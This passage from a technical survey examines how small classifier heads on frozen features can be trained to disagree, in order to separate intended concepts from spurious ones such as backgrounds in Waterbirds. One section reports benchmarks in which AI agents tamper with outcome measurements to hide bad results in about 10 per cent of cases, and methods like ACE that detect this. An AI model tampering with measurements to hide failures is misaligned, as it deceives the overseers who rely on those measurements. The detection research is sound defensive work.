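Users can set such a limit through weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the training loss. Without a limit, diversity losses tend to increase ‖w‖, even when the backbone is frozen. D-BAT and ACE, for example, both reward confident disagreement, and a linear head can always become more confident by scaling up its weights.

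Another option is to project the features onto a few directions before training the heads. With ten directions and an offset, a linear head can produce about 1.5 × 10²² labellings of 700 images, but it cannot produce every labelling of any set of more than 11 images. Projection is a blunter restriction than weight decay because the head cannot learn a concept that lies outside the chosen directions, however cleanly the original features separate it.

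### Measuring capacity with random labels

These bounds describe the worst case. One can measure how much a particular head memorises on particular features by training it on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed such a test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes, which are heads that researchers train to find out what frozen features contain.

Hewitt and Liang took their features from ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they picked a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word appeared. If "dog" was given the adverb tag, the correct answer for "dog" was always "adverb". A head can succeed at this only by memorising each word's tag, but it can still apply those tags to the same words in new sentences.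 Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Head | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 combinations of features | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real tags hardly differs between the four heads, so it doesn't show how much each can memorise. The linear head learned 71 per cent of the random tags, which agrees with Cover's count. Limiting it to ten combinations of features lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7 points on the random ones. That trade-off is good for diversification, because the limit reduces the head's ability to fit arbitrary labels much more than its ability to learn the concept.

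Weight decay and smaller training sets could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the head's inputs during training, did not reliably raise it, even though it was the most popular way to limit probes at the time. The head with 1,000 hidden units learned slightly more of the random tags with dropout (93.4 per cent) than without it.

The trade-off was worse on a harder task, identifying the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The simplest head reached 89.0 per cent accuracy, while heads with one and two hidden layers reached 92.3 and 93.9 per cent. The features evidently contained some grammatical information that the simplest head could not use. Strictly limiting the complexity of heads can exclude an intended concept in the same way.

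*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scores 74.5 per cent on a control task's random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Features that identify each word clearly make random tags easy to learn, whatever the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own results fit this to some extent, since the same linear head was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, where they think words are easier to identify.

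The objection matters when the aim is to learn what the features contain. It matters less for diversification, where the ability to learn an arbitrary labelling is a problem whether it comes from the head or the features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) rightly concludes from low selectivity only that one cannot tell whether the probe has used relevant structure or something spurious.

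A control task for Waterbirds could give each bird species a random label and test the heads on new photographs of the same species. A head that did well could disagree with another head about an arbitrary list of species. The disagreement would persist on held-out photographs, but a person could only memorize the list. Controls can also target one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checks whether probes on a language model's internal states rely on where in a chain of reasoning each state came from. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position alone cannot explain a higher score on the real labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by averages of 0.28 and 0.26 for two models on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In diversification, the corresponding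 shortcut is the difference between source and target images, and a user could check for it by training a head to tell the two sets apart.

### Why strong directions are cheap

The salience premise concerns which of the reachable labellings training selects. A direction's salience is the variance of the features along it. The eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on of the features' covariance matrix are perpendicular directions along which the features vary without correlation. The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along uₖ, and therefore the salience of uₖ.

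Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how salience enters the training of a linear head. Their derivation rescales each direction to have a variance of 1, an operation called whitening:

zₖ = uₖ · (φ(x) − mean) / √λₖ

In these coordinates the score is Σ vₖ zₖ plus a constant, where vₖ = √λₖ · (uₖ · w). Since every zₖ has the same variance, vₖ measures how much direction k contributes to differences in the score. Rewriting the squared norm of the weights in terms of vₖ gives

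‖w‖² = Σ vₖ² / λₖ

The penalty on each contribution is thus divided by the variance of its direction. The effect is large when the eigenvalues differ widely. Take three directions and let each contribute equally, with vₖ = 1:

| Variance λₖ | Weight needed | Cost vₖ² / λₖ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 |

The images are far apart along the widest direction, so a small weight is enough to separate their scores. The same separation along the narrowest direction takes a weight fifty times as large, and because the penalty grows with the square of the weight, it is 2,500 times as large.

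Weight decay applies this penalty explicitly, but a similar preference appears without it. Earlier work that Holstege and colleagues draw on proved that when a linear head can fit every source label, gradient descent on the usual loss drives its weights towards the max-margin classifier. Among the heads that give every source image a score of at least 1 on the correct side, this one has the smallest norm, so it minimises the same sum that weight decay penalises.

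In a simplified version of Waterbirds, the background shifts the features by 5 in either direction, the bird shifts them by 1 along another axis, and the two agree on every source image. The max-margin head uses the smallest weights that give a score of α + β = 1, where α is the background's contribution and β is the bird's. The squared norm of those weights is α²/25 + β², which is smallest when α = 25/26 and β = 1/26. The background therefore determines the predicted label on a mismatched image. This is consistent with the failure of ordinary training on fully correlated Waterbirds, though that result came from training a whole network.

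To measure where a trained head lies, Holstege and colleagues use the Rayleigh quotient, wᵀΣw / wᵀw, where Σ is the covariance matrix. This is the variance of the features along the head's direction. A head that used only the widest direction in the table would have a quotient of 25. If all three directions contributed equally, the quotient would be about 0.03, because most of the head's weight would have to go to the narrowest direction.

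### Removing the preference

If a head is trained on whitened features, the penalty becomes Σ vₖ² and no longer depends on the eigenvalues. Whitening can therefore be used to test the salience premise. If heads rely on the background because it is salient, whitening should reduce that reliance.

Holstege and colleagues first tested whitening on artificial data with 1,000 training points. One feature followed the true label, another followed a spurious attribute on a scale five times as large, and the rest were noise. Label and attribute agreed on 90 per cent of the training points but on only half the test points. As the number of noise features grew, an ordinary linear head did badly on the test points, because it could classify most of the training data by the spurious feature and use the noise to fit the exceptions. With whitening, the head was almost perfect as long as there were fewer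 noise features than training points, and it still did far better than the ordinary head when there were more.

The gain from whitening varied across real benchmarks. Whitening raised accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds images by 13.5 percentage points compared with unprocessed features, and by 23.6 points compared with standardization, which rescales each feature separately without removing correlations. It also gave a significant improvement on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are the spurious cue. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in their sense, and may be needed for the task.

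The Rayleigh quotients support the explanation. Heads trained on unprocessed features lay along the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and heads trained after whitening lay along directions with much smaller ones. This is fairly direct evidence that linear heads favour salient directions and that this preference affects which concept they follow. Unlike in the proposal, however, the backbones were fine-tuned on each benchmark before feature extraction, so the training labels had already shaped the eigenvalues. The Waterbirds data also kept their 240 mismatched training images, which is another difference from the proposal.

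That second difference matters because whitening needs exceptions to the correlation to show which cue is right. Holstege and colleagues prove a formula for the whitened head in the limit of many points and more noise features than points. With the settings of their experiment, it gives a contribution of about 0.97 from the true feature and 0.02 from the spurious one. Their theorem assumes that the correlation is incomplete, but both contributions in the formula approach 0.50 as the exceptions disappear. This extension is an inference from their result, and it suggests that under complete correlation a whitened head would rely equally on bird and background. On a mismatched image the two cues would cancel, and small variations in either would decide the label. This is the same meaningless mixture as the diagonal line in Benoit and colleagues' toy problem. Whitening removes the head's preference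 for the background, but only a diversity loss or new labels can make it favour the bird.

Whitening also gives a direction that holds only noise as much influence as any other, because it stretches a direction with variance 0.01 by a factor of 10 and shrinks one with variance 25 by a factor of 5. The problem is worst when the number of features is close to the number of training points. Some estimated eigenvalues are then almost zero, and dividing by them greatly inflates the corresponding directions. In the artificial data, whitening with the raw covariance matrix performed poorly in this case. Holstege and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, which adjusts the estimated eigenvalues so that the smallest are not so close to zero. On Waterbirds and CelebA, shrinkage improved the average result, but not significantly.

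The preference for salient directions draws the first head to the background, but it also helps diversification by making it harder for every later head to rely on noise. Whitening the features completely would remove that protection.

### Salience and importance

A concept's salience need not reflect how much it matters, even to the backbone. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent facts about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new inputs, and each fact served one output, so the two were equally important to the task.

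The easy fact was far more salient than the hard one. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy fact accounted for over half the variance in the network's final features and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. Part of the difference came from the order of learning. When the network learned the hard fact first in the 2024 experiments, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another part arose because a network can compute a complicated function in several ways, which spreads the variance over more directions.

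Facts true of 10 per cent of the inputs also took up less variance than equally difficult facts true of half. This is partly because the variance of a yes-or-no cue of fixed size is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that have it. A fifth of the birds in the Waterbirds target set are waterbirds, so by this formula the bird cue has 64 per cent of the variance it would have if the classes were equal.

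Two experiments in the 2024 paper bear directly on small heads. One kept only the strongest directions of a network's features. Two directions were enough to recover the easy fact perfectly, but accuracy on the hard fact stayed at chance with fewer than four. When networks learned more easy facts, the hard one moved to still weaker directions. Limiting the heads by projecting features onto their strongest directions could therefore remove an intended concept that the backbone computes well.

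In the other experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' features to predict a label that both facts predicted equally well. When neither fact was very reliable, the classifiers used both about equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. Complete correlation is the extreme of this pattern, so the result is some of the best evidence for the salience premise. The features already contained both facts and neither predicted the label better, yet the classifiers still relied more on the stronger one.

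The link between simplicity and salience is less dependable in image networks. On artificial pictures of single objects, convolutional networks without residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past a layer) represented colour most strongly, as expected, since colour is the easiest property to learn. ResNets also learned colour first but represented shape most strongly. When the pictures contained three objects and the labels were binary, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture, and the differences had mostly faded by the last layer before the output. Because of these mixed results, one cannot assume that a ResNet-50 will represent a background more strongly than a bird without measuring it for the backbone in question.

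The word "bias" is also disputed, because the differences in variance reflect real differences between the concepts and affect, for example, how large a disturbance it takes to change the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that they are sympathetic to this objection. Their main concern is that researchers who treat variance as a measure of importance will draw biased conclusions. They also reject ignoring variance, because many weak directions really are noise. In their simplest network, which has two outputs, all but two dimensions of the final features must be irrelevant to its behaviour.

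This means a concept's salience depends as much on the backbone's training history as on the world. Two backbones that learned the same concepts in a different order could represent them with different strengths, and small heads trained on those backbones could then find different alternatives.

### Which alternative a second head would find first

None of these results covers two heads trained to disagree. The argument below is an inference from the weight penalty. It uses the simplified version of Waterbirds in which the background shifts the features by 5 and the bird shifts them by 1.

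Assume the first head follows the background. The second must still fit the source labels, so its contributions from background and bird must satisfy α + β ≥ 1. To contradict the first head on a mismatched image, it needs a score that favours the bird's label by some amount m, which requires β − α ≥ m. Under these two conditions the cheapest head has

α = (1 − m) / 2 and β = (1 + m) / 2

If the loss requires only slight disagreement, with m = 0.2, the head takes 60 per cent of its score from the bird and 40 per cent from the background. It relies on the bird, the weaker cue, no more than the loss requires. At m = 1, the head must be as confident on mismatched images as on source images, so the background's weight, α, is zero and the head follows the bird alone. If the loss requires still more confidence, α becomes negative and the head counts the background cue in reverse. Small heads would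 therefore be most likely to follow a clean concept when the required confidence is similar on the source and target images.

A third cue might also fit the source labels, such as the overall colour of the scene, with a shift of 3. A head that relied on colour would have a penalty of 1/9, compared with 1 for a head that relied on the bird. If colour conflicts with the background on enough target images to produce the disagreement the loss requires, the second head should learn colour, and it would take a third head to learn the bird. More generally, heads should learn the cues that fit the source labels roughly in order of salience, reaching the weaker ones only once the loss has ruled out the stronger ones. The target data can change this order, because a head that relies on a strong cue will rarely disagree with the first head if that cue seldom conflicts with the first head's predictions.

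Memorisation is an alternative to all of these. The second head could follow the background and use noise in the features to reverse its answer on each mismatched image separately. In the artificial data of Holstege and colleagues, the noise part of each feature vector has a squared length of 400. If these parts are nearly perpendicular for different images, moving one score from −1 to 1 adds 4/400, or 0.01, to the squared length of the head's weight vector. Following the background adds 0.04.

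| Mismatched target images | Cost of background plus memorised exceptions | Cost of following the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 600 | 6.04 | 1 |

Memorising gets harder as the number of images grows, while learning a rule does not. Memorising is much easier than learning a rule with ten mismatched images, but much harder with the 600 or so in the Waterbirds target set. On this reasoning, a large target set does as much as a small head to make disagreements follow rules. Less noise in the features would have the same effect.

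Real training may not follow this order. The calculation finds the smallest-norm head that meets a fixed requirement, but diversity losses are not convex, so gradient descent may settle on a head with a larger norm. ACE in particular strengthens whatever differences its heads start with. An easy test would be to run the same diversification method on ordinary and whitened features, with the same weight decay, and compare the heads' Rayleigh quotients. If salience determines which alternative the second head finds, whitening should change the result.

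## What experiments with diverse heads have found

Most experiments with diverse heads train the backbone along with the heads, but one older method comes closer to training heads on frozen features. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) trained a set of similar models on the same labels and penalised them for relying on the input in similar ways. Pagliardini and colleagues describe these models as sharing a fixed encoder. The table compares this method with the three studies that supply most of the results.

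| Study | Backbone | Heads | What pushes them apart | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Trained | Usually two linear heads | Low mutual information on target data | Mostly accuracy on the intended concept |
| Daniels and colleagues | Apparently trained | Two heads | Confident disagreement on selected target inputs | Accuracy on both concepts |
| Benoit and colleagues | Trained, from ten starting points | Linear heads (DivDis) or whole networks (D-BAT) | Low mutual information or contradiction on target data | Accuracy on the intended concept, and how consistently new networks learn a head's labels |
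| Teney and colleagues | Fixed encoder in some tests, whole small networks in others | Up to 96 models | Different gradients on source data | Accuracy |

One head's accuracy on the intended concept does not show what the other head bases its predictions on. Only one of the three studies with trained backbones, by Daniels and colleagues, scored both heads on photographs.

### One useful head from a few labels

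Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with several alternatives on the fully correlated Waterbirds images:

| Method | Birds labelled correctly, worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% |
| Two ordinary models combined | 34.8% |
| Better of two ordinary models, chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis without the balance term | 77.5% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

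Just Train Twice and Group DRO give extra weight to hard examples, but the training data contained no mismatched images for them to emphasise, and both did worse than random guessing. Choosing the better of two ordinary models hardly helped either, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ.

The 7 per cent for ordinary training may be unusually low. Benoit and colleagues measured 30.1 per cent, close to the score for two ordinary models in the table, on the same task with the same kind of pretrained network. They measured only 70.5 per cent for DivDis, after switching off its data augmentation and using a different copy of the dataset. The gain from diversification is large in both studies, but a ten-point difference between methods means little when the results come from different laboratories.

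DivDis also needed few target labels. Lee and colleagues compared it with two methods that they gave between 4 and 128 labelled target images. One added the images to the source data and trained as usual. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained a network on the source data and then retrained only its last layer on the labelled images. DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both methods even when they had 128.

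DivDis needed less from the labels because it used them only to choose between two trained heads, while Deep Feature Reweighting used them to fit every weight of a new head. DivDis also trained on about 1,200 unlabelled target images, which neither of the other methods used. In half of these images, the bird and background were mismatched. Deep Feature Reweighting does put a small head on frozen features, but its backbone had first been trained on photographs that always showed birds against their usual background. Its weaker result is therefore poor evidence against freezing a backbone that was never trained on the source data.

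DivDis did not always improve on ordinary training. Lee and colleagues built four tasks from CelebA, each pairing a target attribute with a rival one that was fully correlated with it in the training data. DivDis raised worst-group accuracy from 57.0 to 85.6 per cent for an open mouth (paired with lipstick), from 41.1 to 68.5 per cent for attractiveness (with smiling) and from 23.0 to 73.5 per cent for heavy make-up (with big lips). For wavy hair (with high cheekbones), accuracy fell from 71.9 to 67.1 per cent. The ordinary classifier's predictions already tracked wavy hair fairly well. If the two attributes are correlated among the target photographs, minimising mutual information would also have pushed the heads away from learning one attribute each.

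The gain was much smaller on the chest X-rays. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, from 0.717 to 0.737. A method that used the same unlabelled images without a diversity loss reached 0.721. For patients with a drain, DivDis scored 0.902, slightly below the 0.904 of ordinary training, which is consistent with a head that relies somewhat less on drains. Real X-rays contain some exceptions to the correlation between drains and the diagnosis, so ordinary training was less misleading on them than on the altered Waterbirds data.

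### What the other head learned

The clearest test of both heads is the comparison that Daniels and colleagues made on the original Waterbirds data. The full results also cover ordinary training, D-BAT and ACE with a lower bound of 0.1:

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
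| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

DivDis and the stricter version of ACE perform about equally well on birds. Their average and worst-group results both differ by less than the variation between DivDis runs, which has a standard deviation of 8.1 points in the worst group.

The background scores can overstate how often a head follows the background, because half the test images are matched, and on those a head can get the background right by following the bird. A head that followed the bird perfectly would still score 50 per cent on the background. If DivDis's second head was right on every matched image, its score of 72.9 per cent means that it followed the background on only 46 per cent of the mismatched images. If it was right on 95 per cent of the matched images, that share rises to 51 per cent. The same calculation gives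 81 to 86 per cent for ACE.

When bird and background conflicted, DivDis's "background" head followed the bird about as often as the background, so someone who took it for a background classifier would mispredict its output on about half of those images. ACE's second head comes much closer to a distinction a person could apply, though it still errs on about one in six mismatched images.

One possible reason for the mixture is that the 240 mismatched source images are labelled by bird. A head that followed the background exactly would get all of them wrong, so the source loss pushes both heads towards predicting the bird. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Daniels and colleagues also found that DivDis predicted the bird more accurately than the background when the two were perfectly correlated. They saw the same pattern on CelebA, where DivDis predicted hair colour more accurately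 than gender.

DivDis's balance term may contribute, if the comparison kept it. Suppose the user expects four landbirds for every waterbird, as in the Waterbirds target set. A head that follows the bird then has a balance penalty of about zero. One that follows the background labels half the images "waterbird" and has a penalty of

0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.22

The correct background head is thus not the cheapest one, even though its mutual information with the bird head is zero.

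The network could learn the background. When Daniels and colleagues supplied background labels for the source images, DivDis's background accuracy rose to 92.4 per cent and ACE's to 94.8. D-BAT changed even more, with its bird accuracy rising from 60.2 to 89.6 per cent, probably because its first model now learned the background cleanly and the second had a clear rule to contradict. When the first head relies on a mixture of bird and background, a second head trained to disagree with it tends to learn another mixture of the two.

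### How the mix rate changes the result

Daniels and colleagues tested how the mix rate affects accuracy on six fully correlated datasets. Three were simple: clusters of points in a square, digits joined to pictures of clothes, and digits joined to pictures of vehicles. The others were Waterbirds, CelebA and a binary version of MultiNLI. For each dataset, they built target sets with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, trained every method with three random seeds, and averaged accuracy over both concepts.

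The results largely matched the assumptions built into the losses. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but lost accuracy as conflicts became more common because it used only a small share of them. ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but poorly below that. Choosing a bound is therefore still difficult for a user who knows nothing about the mix rate. Raising the bound gradually during training, as ACE does by default, helped considerably when the final bound was too high.

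The comparison may favour ACE slightly, because Daniels and colleagues tuned the methods mainly by their total loss on held-out data, which predicts test accuracy better for ACE than for the other methods. Users of ACE would have the same advantage, but the other methods might have done better if tuned with a few target labels.

Benoit and colleagues found a similar pattern in images that join digits to vehicles, using LeNet, a small image network. A method could lose up to 30 percentage points at mix rates other than its best one. Retuning the weight of the diversity loss at each mix rate did not make up the difference.

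The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces. For the fully correlated CelebA task with hair colour and gender, Benoit and colleagues report these average accuracies on hair colour:

| Mix rate of the target data | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

At a mix rate of 0, hair colour and gender never conflict, so the target data cannot help separate them. Both methods scored at least eight points higher than this baseline with either of the other target sets, and choosing the less suitable of the two lowered the score by less than two points. The digit experiments differed in using very large weights on the diversity loss to enforce disagreement fully. The best mix rate does depend on the loss, but the 30-point fall is not typical of every dataset.

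Benoit and colleagues also repeated their points-in-a-square task with a three-layer network instead of a straight line. This is a small test of head size, because both kinds of head received the same two fixed coordinates. The network found the intended rule under the same conditions as the line, at a mix rate of 1 for D-BAT and 0.5 for DivDis-Seq. Restricting the head to a straight line did not help when the loss did not suit the target data. But with only two coordinates and 5,000 target points, even the larger head had little opportunity to memorise, so this task cannot show how well small heads prevent memorisation.

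### Detecting tampered measurements

The test on language models used data about the actions of AI agents, with several measurements of whether each action's outcome was good. On the trusted source data the measurements are always accurate, so "all measurements are positive" and "the outcome was really good" give the same label. On the harder target data, an agent has tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome in about 10 per cent of cases. The classifier has to tell real successes from faked ones.

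Here, tampering makes bad outcomes look good but never the reverse, so Daniels and colleagues used ACE to encourage only one pattern of disagreement. They also didn't need labels to choose a head, because the head that outputs "no" when the apparent and real outcomes conflict is the one meant to follow the real outcome.

The experiments compared ACE and DivDis with two simple baselines on two benchmarks, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, using language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters and eight random seeds. One baseline used only the trusted examples, and the other used the model's own prediction of the measurements. ACE and DivDis beat both baselines on both benchmarks, and ACE did better than DivDis, especially on Generated Stories.

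A more specialised method did best by training a classifier to recognise cases where contradictory measurements suggest a failed attempt at tampering. Its AUROC was 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault, where ACE came within 0.01, and 0.961 on Generated Stories. It needs agents whose tampering sometimes fails and leaves traces, whereas ACE used no measurements from the untrusted data. ACE could therefore be useful against an agent that always tampers successfully, though the benchmarks did not test this.

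These scores also vary between laboratories. The benchmark's developers had reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same specialised method. Daniels and colleagues suspect that random differences in the starting model explain the gap, and they warn against comparing their results directly with the earlier ones. The AUROC measures only the head meant to predict real outcomes, so it does not show whether the other head followed the measurements or something else, such as the difficulty of the case.

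### The effect of the pretrained starting point

If small heads depend on the backbone for meaningful features, the choice of backbone should matter a great deal. Benoit and colleagues tested ten starting points, two of them untrained and eight pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand labelled categories. Some pretraining methods used the category labels ("supervised") and others only the images ("self-supervised"). The table gives the worst-group accuracy on fully correlated Waterbirds for eight of the ten:

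| Starting network | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untrained | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, supervised and trained to resist small image changes | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% |
| Vision transformer, untrained | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Vision transformer, self-supervised (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
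| Vision transformer, self-supervised (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| Vision transformer, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

D-BAT scored about 10 points lower with the second-best network than with the best, and DivDis about 21 points lower. The four versions of ResNet-50 in the table have the same architecture, so the differences between them come from pretraining. Supervised ResNet-50 plausibly did well because ImageNet's categories include many kinds of birds. But supervision alone was not enough, since with the supervised vision transformer DivDis did worse than ordinary training.

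The ranking also depended on the diversification method. With DINO, D-BAT reached 47.6 per cent and DivDis 11.2, so a backbone that suits one method may fail with another. The methods differ in their losses, in whether the heads share a backbone and in whether they train together, and the table does not show which difference was responsible.

Accuracy after ordinary training was a poor predictor of accuracy after diversification. With the MAE transformer, ordinary training reached only 11.9 per cent, but D-BAT's second model reached 55.5 per cent. The low first score was due more to the model relying on the background than to an inability to learn about birds. It remains unclear whether the pretrained features already separated the birds, because D-BAT trained the whole network and could have developed new features. ImageNet accuracy was no better a predictor. MAE had the highest ImageNet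 accuracy of the eight after fine-tuning, but was not the best choice on either dataset in this comparison.

The second dataset was Office-Home, which has 65 categories of everyday objects. The networks trained on product photographs and clip art and were tested on real-world photographs. Both methods now did best with the supervised vision transformer, on which D-BAT reached 79.2 per cent accuracy, DivDis 70.7 and ordinary training 75.9. Across the ten networks, D-BAT's second model beat ordinary training in eight cases, by at most about six points, while DivDis did worse than ordinary training in seven. Office-Home has no labels for a rival concept, so these scores cannot show whether the disagreements were meaningful.

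Pretraining affected which rules the heads learned more than it affected how learnable those rules were. Benoit and colleagues repeated their consistency test on Waterbirds with heads from pretrained backbones. New networks agreed on 86 per cent of unseen images for both methods, slightly less than for heads from untrained backbones. But pretraining raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3 to 59.1 per cent for D-BAT and from 28.9 to 81.3 per cent for DivDis.

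This is fairly good evidence that pretraining can make disagreement follow a human concept. It is weaker evidence that using small heads helps, because the untrained and pretrained networks were equally flexible during diversification. Useful features seem to have helped even though the heads could still change them.

In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues showed that the best network depends on the target data. They used two arbitrary labellings of small photographs, one that a simple fully connected network learns easily and one that a ResNet-18 does. Both labellings matched the intended concept on the source data. In each of two target sets, the intended concept always conflicted with one labelling and was uncorrelated with the other.

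| Target data | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept always conflicts with the fully connected network's preferred labelling | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Concept always conflicts with ResNet-18's preferred labelling | 55.4% | 77.0% |

These are D-BAT's accuracies on the intended concept, where random guessing scores 50 per cent. D-BAT needs a target set on which its first model is always wrong, and the first model learns whichever labelling its architecture is biased towards. With frozen features, the backbone would similarly influence which labelling the first head learns. Even if the backbone's features encode the intended concept, results could still be poor if the cue the first head learns is uncorrelated with that concept on the target data.

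### Adding more heads

On Waterbirds, Benoit and colleagues found that increasing the number of heads from two to five did not help find the intended concept, although one would expect extra heads to find a weak cue after others had learned the stronger ones. They used the second-best network for each method. The best DivDis head scored 49.4 per cent in its worst group with two heads, 51.7 with three, 49.6 with four and 48.4 with five. D-BAT's best result stayed at 57.1 per cent because every later model was worse than the second. On Office-Home, the best result changed by less than three points.

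DivDis got worse with many heads. Benoit and colleagues suggest that the loss becomes hard to minimise beyond about eight heads because it averages over all pairs. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads add very little to the average. A loss based on the most similar pair might avoid this problem.

More heads did help when the data contained more than two clear concepts. Lee and colleagues used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and an object from the CIFAR dataset. Each picture predicted the label perfectly in the source data, but the four were uncorrelated in the target data. For each concept, the table gives the accuracy of the head that predicted it best. Random guessing scores 50 per cent.

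| Concept | Best achievable | DivDis, 2 heads | DivDis, 4 heads | Gradient penalty, 16 separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| House number | 89.7% | 66.5% | 75.1% | 72.1% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR object | 68.7% | 51.5% | 53.4% | 58.4% |

With four heads, DivDis gained 99 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing on digits (the easiest concept), 63 per cent on house numbers, 59 per cent on clothing and 18 per cent on CIFAR objects (the hardest). The salience premise predicts this order, but the networks were small and trained from scratch, so the result is more about how easily each concept is learned than about the variance of pretrained features.

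The collages also show that having one head per concept does not guarantee that each head will follow one. There were four heads for four concepts, but for three of the concepts, no head came close to the best achievable accuracy. In a simpler task with three input numbers that all predicted the label, Lee and colleagues correlated each head's output with each number. Independently trained models relied on all three about equally, whereas the DivDis heads came much closer to relying on one each. Diversification can separate cues when each is its own input number, but separating them in pictures is harder.

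### Perpendicular heads on fixed features

Teney and colleagues introduced the gradient penalty in the last column of the collage table. A model's input gradient gives, for each part of the input, how much the model's score would change if that part changed slightly. The penalty applies when two models' gradients point in similar directions on the source data, so training needs no target data. Teney and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for visual recognition on biased data and for generalisation to new visual styles.

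The penalty takes a simple form when the input is a frozen feature vector and the model is a linear head, because the gradient is then the weight vector w for every image. Two heads have no alignment when

w₁ · w₂ = 0

In the points-in-a-square task, making the second head perpendicular to the first gives the right answer if the first head follows the background exactly, because the only perpendicular direction is then the bird axis, whatever the mix rate. If the first head mixes background and bird, the perpendicular head is also a mixture and may not fit the source labels.

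Perpendicular weights are a weaker guarantee that heads differ when there are many features. Suppose two features both measure how much water an image contains. If one head used the first feature and another used the second, their weights would be perpendicular, but they would give the same label to almost every image. Two random directions among 2,048 features are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of only about 0.02, so a penalty on alignment could be almost zero before it had changed what either head relies on.

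These are inferences from the form of the penalty, but they fit the results of Lee and colleagues. They reimplemented the method with two models on fully correlated Waterbirds and measured a worst-group accuracy of 33.4 per cent, slightly below that of two independently trained models. They do not say whether they froze the backbone for this comparison. Using only two models also restricts the method severely, since it can use dozens. Teney and colleagues note that a later extension needs fewer models.

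On the collages, the reimplemented gradient method with sixteen separate models reached 86.3 per cent accuracy on house numbers. Doubling the width and height of the pictures reduced this to 49.6 per cent, while DivDis with four heads fell only from 75.1 to 73.0. Lee and colleagues attribute the gradient method's failure to the larger number of input values. The method also failed when its models shared a backbone, with accuracy near 50 per cent on everything except digits. DivDis had an advantage in all these comparisons because it trained on unlabelled collages in which the concepts conflicted.

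DivDis or ACE with frozen features would avoid some of these problems by comparing the heads' outputs on target images. If two heads both relied on water, their outputs on those images would be nearly identical, so the diversity loss would remain high even if their weights were perpendicular.

### Comparing frozen and trained backbones

None of these four studies compares a frozen backbone with a trained one under the same diversity loss, so none isolates the effect of freezing. Their closest comparisons change something else. Deep Feature Reweighting retrained only the last layer, but it had no diversity loss and used a backbone already trained on the correlated data. Benoit and colleagues changed the initial weights and then trained every network in full. The collage tests compared shared with separate networks, but the shared part was trainable too.

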